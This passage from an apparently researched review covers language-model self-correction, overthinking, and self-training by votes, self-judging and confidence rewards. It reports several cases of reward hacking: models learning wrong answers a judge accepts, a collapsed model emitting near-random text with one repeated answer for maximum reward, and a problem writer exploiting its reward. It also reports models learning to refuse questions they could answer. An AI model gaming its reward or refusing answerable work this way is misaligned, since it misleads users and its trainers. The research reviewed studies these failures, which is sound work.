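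*First Try Matters* examined why models trained on long, reflective reasoning do so well. It took correct responses that reached the right answer more than six times, cut them off after the first, second and later candidate answers, and trained two ordinary models on each version. Each training set contained 28 million tokens. Models trained on responses with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on responses with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. Examples of reflection seem to teach a model to solve problems rather than to fix mistakes, which agrees with the results of Zhao and colleagues.

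*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking helped even less often. In its tests, checks after the first answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting.

These counts begin once the model has an answer, so they leave out mistakes it catches earlier. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined checks on intermediate steps, such as recalculating a sum. When a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to lead to the right final answer (20% against 5%). Self-correction in reasoning models may therefore happen mainly before the first answer, where comparing first and final answers can't detect it.

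Larger changes of direction have worked less well. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and saved copies at regular intervals. They collected more than a million responses to mathematics problems, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, and used GPT-4o to classify whether each response switched strategies partway through.

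The model changed strategy partway through only 6.3% of responses, and these shifts did not become reliably more helpful as training progressed. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of responses with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Part of the gap exists because the model changes strategy more often on hard problems, but a difference of about 8 percentage points remained after adjusting for the problem. This doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because the model has more cause to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro added a prompt to reconsider after the model had finished, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

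### Reasoning past the answer

If most late checks confirm an answer the model already has, much of the text after that point is wasted. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) estimated how much by finding the earliest step at which a model's trial answer matched its eventual one. Across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

A developer couldn't simply remove all of these tokens, because identifying the step requires knowing the final answer. While the model is still working, a trial answer that it will keep looks much like one that it will drop. The early-stopping rule in *First Try Matters* saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, about as much as the later reflections had contributed.

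A model that reasons at length can also abandon a right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking, and uses verbose overthinking for extra text that leaves a right answer in place. The two don't always occur together. Models that reason about images wrote between about five and 18 unnecessary statements after reaching a right answer, but even those with short reasoning could abandon right answers.

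*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures both kinds of loss by cutting a finished chain of thought at successive steps and sampling new answers from each point. The earliest point with the highest accuracy becomes the reference. Tokens after it count as excess, and any fall in accuracy by the end counts as harm. This method can never show that reasoning past the reference point helped, because that point is chosen for having the highest accuracy. Random variation in the sampled answers will also make the extra reasoning look harmful in some chains where it isn't.

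Doubtful wording is a possible signal for when to stop a model's response. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), phrases such as "wait, no" were more than four times as common in incorrect responses as in correct ones, and the pattern remained among responses of similar length. These phrases may only be a sign that the model is struggling, in which case stopping there would save tokens but not correct the answer.

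### Newer models on picture puzzles

The models in most of these studies are small or more than a year old. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested 11 newer ones on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They chose these puzzles because solving them often requires a new interpretation. For responses in which both a first and a final answer were visible, the results for six of the models, in per cent, were:

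| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 58.4 | 22.8 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6 | 86.4 | 15.8 | 1.8 |

All 11 models finished with higher accuracy than they started with, gaining between 0.6 and 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected almost a quarter of its wrong answers, far more than one would expect from the older counts. Still, every model left more than three-quarters of its wrong first answers uncorrected.

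The table is a poor guide to which model is best. Doubao got only 41.2% of all 400 puzzles right, so the puzzles where it gave two visible answers were unusually easy for it. The recorded reasoning also varied from about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19,200 for Kimi K3. The GPT model's visible text is probably a fraction of its reasoning, and corrections in the rest would not count.

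Guo and colleagues also traced what happened between the two answers, using language models to label each stage. In 33% to 67% of responses where a model explicitly identified a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao failed to adopt 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found. Two labelling models agreed only moderately on individual events, but these failures are frequent enough that mislabelling is unlikely to explain them all.

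One possible cause is that the earlier reasoning keeps the model from dropping its first idea. To test this, Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models after they had identified a conflict and while their current answer was wrong. The models then continued with either all their previous reasoning or only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence. Removing the reasoning reduced how often Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer from 47.7% to 9.1% of 44 cases. But the share of right answers rose only from 11.4% to 15.9%, or two more puzzles, because the model mostly switched to a different wrong answer. When its first answer had been right, removing the reasoning led to more mistakes.

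## Training a model on its own judgements

SCoRe and the reasoning models learned from known correct answers. Self-evolution can also work without them, by training the model on the answers it judges best. The updated model then repeats the cycle of answering, judging and training. This is a narrower version of the four-phase cycle that Tao and colleagues describe.

*STaR* (2022) uses the same cycle with an outside judge. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and a program keeps the solutions that reach the known answer. When the model fails, it gets the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. It then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats. The starting model must do better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions also cause trouble because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer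 by luck. Training this way can make a model's confidence less accurate, according to *EpiCaR* (2026).

An answer key can let bad reasoning through, but it never rewards a wrong final answer. A model's own judgement can do both.

### The generation-verification gap

Training on self-selected answers can help only if the selected answers are better than the rest. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this before any training takes place. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of model $f$, and let $f[w]$ be the same model's answers after weighting each one by the model's own score. The generation-verification gap is

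$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Christina's party ten times and gets it right four times. It then approves three of the four right answers and two of the six wrong ones. Accuracy is 40% among all ten answers and 60% among the five it approved, so the gap is 20 points. If it had approved half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, accuracy among the approved answers would still be 40% and the gap would be zero.

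In general, if a share $a$ of the answers is right, and the model approves a share $s$ of the right answers and $e$ of the wrong ones, accuracy among the approved answers is

$$\frac{a s}{a s + (1-a)e}$$

The gap is positive only when $s$ is larger than $e$. GPT-4's verdicts on graph colourings do not meet this condition. Only 17% of the colourings it approved were right, compared with 24% of all those it judged.

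The example also suggests why repeated rounds stop helping. If training makes the model produce only answers like the five it approved, and its verdicts don't change, it will approve all of its new answers. The gap will then be zero, even though 40% of those answers are still wrong.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models that had only learned to continue text, using 128 answers per question. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every size of Qwen-2, including the largest, which got 41% right. This is unsurprising, because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, three of the four sizes had no useful gap, but the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy would rise from 8.8% to 25.8% if it kept only the solutions it approved.

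Song and colleagues found almost no positive gaps for the smallest models on mathematics. To compare models of different strength, they divided the gap by the room left for improvement, which is 20/60, or a third, in the example. When models reasoned before scoring an answer, this relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train them.

### Training on the majority vote

Researchers can choose training solutions by taking a vote among a model's answers, without asking the model to judge them. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, had Google's PaLM answer each training question 32 times, kept every solution that reached the most common answer, and trained PaLM on those solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5% when PaLM gave one answer per test question, and from 74.4% to 82.1% when the most common of several answers was used.

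After training, a single answer was nearly as accurate as a vote over dozens of samples had been before, so much of the benefit is that the model needs less computation to reach the same accuracy. Comparing votes before and after training is a fairer test of new ability, and by that measure accuracy rose by 1.1 to 7.7 points on six benchmarks. Huang, Gu and colleagues ran only one round of training, so they could not see whether the gains would stall in later rounds.

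Test-time reinforcement learning takes a new vote before every update. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied it to the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. The model answers a question 64 times, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. The accuracies before and after training, in per cent, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
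|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

(AMC is another mathematics competition, easier than AIME.)

The largest gains start from low baselines. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained as an assistant, and this training brought it to about the MATH-500 score that Ma and colleagues report for Alibaba's assistant version. Before this training, a smaller model in the same series solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't explain its low score on the easiest. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 afterwards, so it probably learned, among other things, to stop rambling and give an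 answer. Qwen3-8B is better evidence of real improvement because it had already been trained extensively.

Single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat the untrained model's vote among 64 answers on every benchmark in that comparison. This is possible because the votes change as the model improves. But *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) found only modest gains in a similar experiment that compared votes before and after training. Training also uses far more computation than a single vote, and neither study compared the two with equal computation.

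### Why wrong votes do not always ruin training

On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose ten samples for Christina's party include 18 twice, the correct 24 once and seven other wrong answers, all different. The vote picks 18, so the two 18s wrongly earn a reward and the 24 wrongly earns nothing. The other seven samples correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

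The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks. The model began with an accuracy of 12.9%, so giving every response a reward of zero would have been right about 87% of the time. Also, whenever the vote is wrong, every response it rewards is wrong too.

Repeated training can then strengthen the mistake. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how the majority answer's probability $p$ would change if training fully optimised the reward in each round:

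$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

$\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2 and the model answers 18 dollars 60% of the time, successive updates raise that share to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. The formula does not depend on whether 18 is right. In practice each update moves the share in the same direction, but by less than the formula gives.

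A model can train on its own majority vote by treating its most common answer to a question as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates voting errors due to chance in a small sample from those that would remain however many answers were sampled. The second kind is generally impossible to identify without outside information, so the paper's method addresses only the first, by making smaller updates when the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 settings.

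### When the model marks its own answers

A model can score its own answers to open-ended requests, where voting doesn't work. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first trained it on 3,200 conversations written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new request and scored each one out of five. They then trained it to make the highest-scoring answer to each request more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.

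After the initial training, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.9% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate rose to 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4% after two, when the experiment ended. The second gain was smaller than the first, but there was no sign of a stall yet.

It is less clear whether the answers became more accurate. Their average length more than doubled, and judges tend to favor longer answers, while the model's score on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Human raters who compared answers to 50 requests also preferred the later versions, but the raters were the researchers themselves, though they did not know which model had written each answer.

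The model also became slightly better at judging. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. Training on the initial examples of judging, which the researchers had selected using human rankings, had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The researchers also used another company's model, Claude 2, to choose when to stop each round of training, so the procedure was not purely intrinsic.

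A model trained against a judge can learn to give answers that the judge scores highly but that are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a variant called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgements and trains to improve them, because a judge that stays the same becomes easier to exploit. But the model may make the same mistakes when grading its judgements as it made when judging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training against a judge that had no reference answers produced errors that the judge tended to accept, as did judges from other model families.

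*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when a judge tends to reject a certain kind of answer, the model trained on its judgements learns to refuse questions of that kind, even when it could answer correctly. Using several judges doesn't help if they share this tendency. Rewarding agreement among the model's own samples avoided this problem and worked as well as rewarding matches with an answer key, but training still did not beat taking the most common answer among the model's samples.

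### Confidence as the reward

The simplest reward needs neither a vote nor a judge. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident in each token it writes. For a response of $n$ tokens, its measure of self-certainty is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probabilities for token $t$ and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The term is zero when the model has no preference and grows as its probabilities become more uneven. For the toy model's four words, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, it is about 0.20.

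A model can raise its confidence without improving its answers. He et al. compared self-certainty and voting with three other confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. Two rewards that averaged uncertainty over tokens led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. The model declined more slowly when trained with self-certainty or voting.

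They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using one of these confidence rewards. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

### How long the gains last

Some experiments count rounds, in which the model answers a whole set of questions before training on them, and others count steps, each of which is one update on a small batch. Four studies measured how long training could continue:

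| Study | Judgement | Model and questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The model's verdicts | Qwen-1.5, 7 to 72 billion parameters, GSM8K | The gap was near zero after two or three rounds |
| Yuan and colleagues | Marks out of five | Llama 2 70B, general requests | Still improving after two rounds |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 17,398 problems | Accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |
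| He and colleagues | Vote | Qwen3-1.7B, about 17,000 problems | Collapse at around 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings |
| He and colleagues | Vote | Qwen3-1.7B, 32 or 128 problems | No collapse in 600 steps |

In Song and colleagues' experiments, larger models did not keep improving for more rounds than smaller ones. Some of the first-round gain for the two smaller models came only from putting the answer in the required format.

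In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, training by voting at first kept pace with training on known answers, but it peaked at about 75% of the level that training on known answers eventually reached. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the model's answers to each problem all match.

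Why does this happen with 17,000 problems and not with 32? Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Each problem gets only a small share of the updates in a large set, so the model takes longer to settle on an answer to it. Meanwhile every problem can reinforce a shared tendency, such as a preference for a certain number. In a simplified mathematical model, the tendency takes over when the number of problems exceeds about

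$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where $\lambda$ is how strongly the tendency affects each problem, $\delta$ is its size at the start, and $G$ is larger when the model is less confident. Halving $\lambda$ roughly quadruples the number of problems the model can train on safely. In a small network, removing the shared tendency prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. This supports the mechanism, although the formula's predictions for that network were not accurate.

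A model's answers become less varied well before a collapse. Song and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of $k$ samples was right. Over repeated rounds of training, the share of questions solved rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the model had lost some rare right answers. Less variety also makes later votes less useful. Huang, Gu and colleagues got the best voting results from PaLM at a temperature of 0.7 before training and 1.2 afterwards, and they attribute the change to less varied answers.

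Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak, before the decline, by testing the model on 1% of the problems, though this requires known answers for them. Collecting the votes only once, from the original model, kept training stable with similar accuracy. Training on only the third of the problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse and needed no known answers.

Decline may not be inevitable. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) used KITE to train a small Llama model for nine rounds, and the model's scores rose on every benchmark throughout. But the gains shrank steadily, which suggests a limit. When training is short, vote labels can also work almost as well as known answers. In *Better, Faster* (2026), they produced an average gain of 6.14%, slightly less than known answers did.

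### Gains from random rewards

A gain after self-training doesn't prove that the model's judgement caused it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on the right answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

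One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that the usual chat format greatly lowered Qwen's starting score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score Qwen achieved without that format. Rewarding wrong majority answers also raised Qwen's accuracy, but barely changed Llama's or lowered it.

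Another explanation is that the training algorithm limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, which could favour what the model already tends to do even when the rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that random rewards can help when the starting model can already produce the useful behaviour and the prompt calls for it.

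These explanations could all be partly right, and they change how much the earlier results show. Voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points, but random rewards gave the same model more than half that gain. Llama-3.1-8B's 15.1-point gain from voting is better evidence that the vote carried useful information, since random rewards do little for Llama models. A proper test would include a random reward as a control on each model and benchmark.

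### Rewards from code and proof checkers

In self-play, a model writes problems and then learns from trying to solve them. The rewards can be internal or external. R-Zero uses internal rewards. The problem writer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and the solver learns from the majority vote among its own answers. Absolute Zero and AlphaProof use external feedback, even though no person supplies an answer. Absolute Zero runs the programs the model writes, and AlphaProof uses a proof checker.

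The difference matters because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the model's confidence. He and colleagues therefore expect external rewards to support longer training. Their evidence comes from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must reach a target number. But the reward in that test seems to have been the model's own verdict on its solution, which would make it intrinsic and an exception to the usual decline. The rewards became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the solutions kept improving. A version of the model with assistant training rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking a sum is easy, as with the satisfiability puzzles, so this result may not extend to tasks where the model is a poor judge.

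External rewards don't guarantee steady progress either. In one run in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a program graded the code that Qwen2.5-7B wrote. The share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite formal proofs. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, then results levelled off or got worse, which the paper says happened because the model had already learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite a proof. In self-play, the problem writer can also exploit its own reward, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that blames this for the plateau in long runs.
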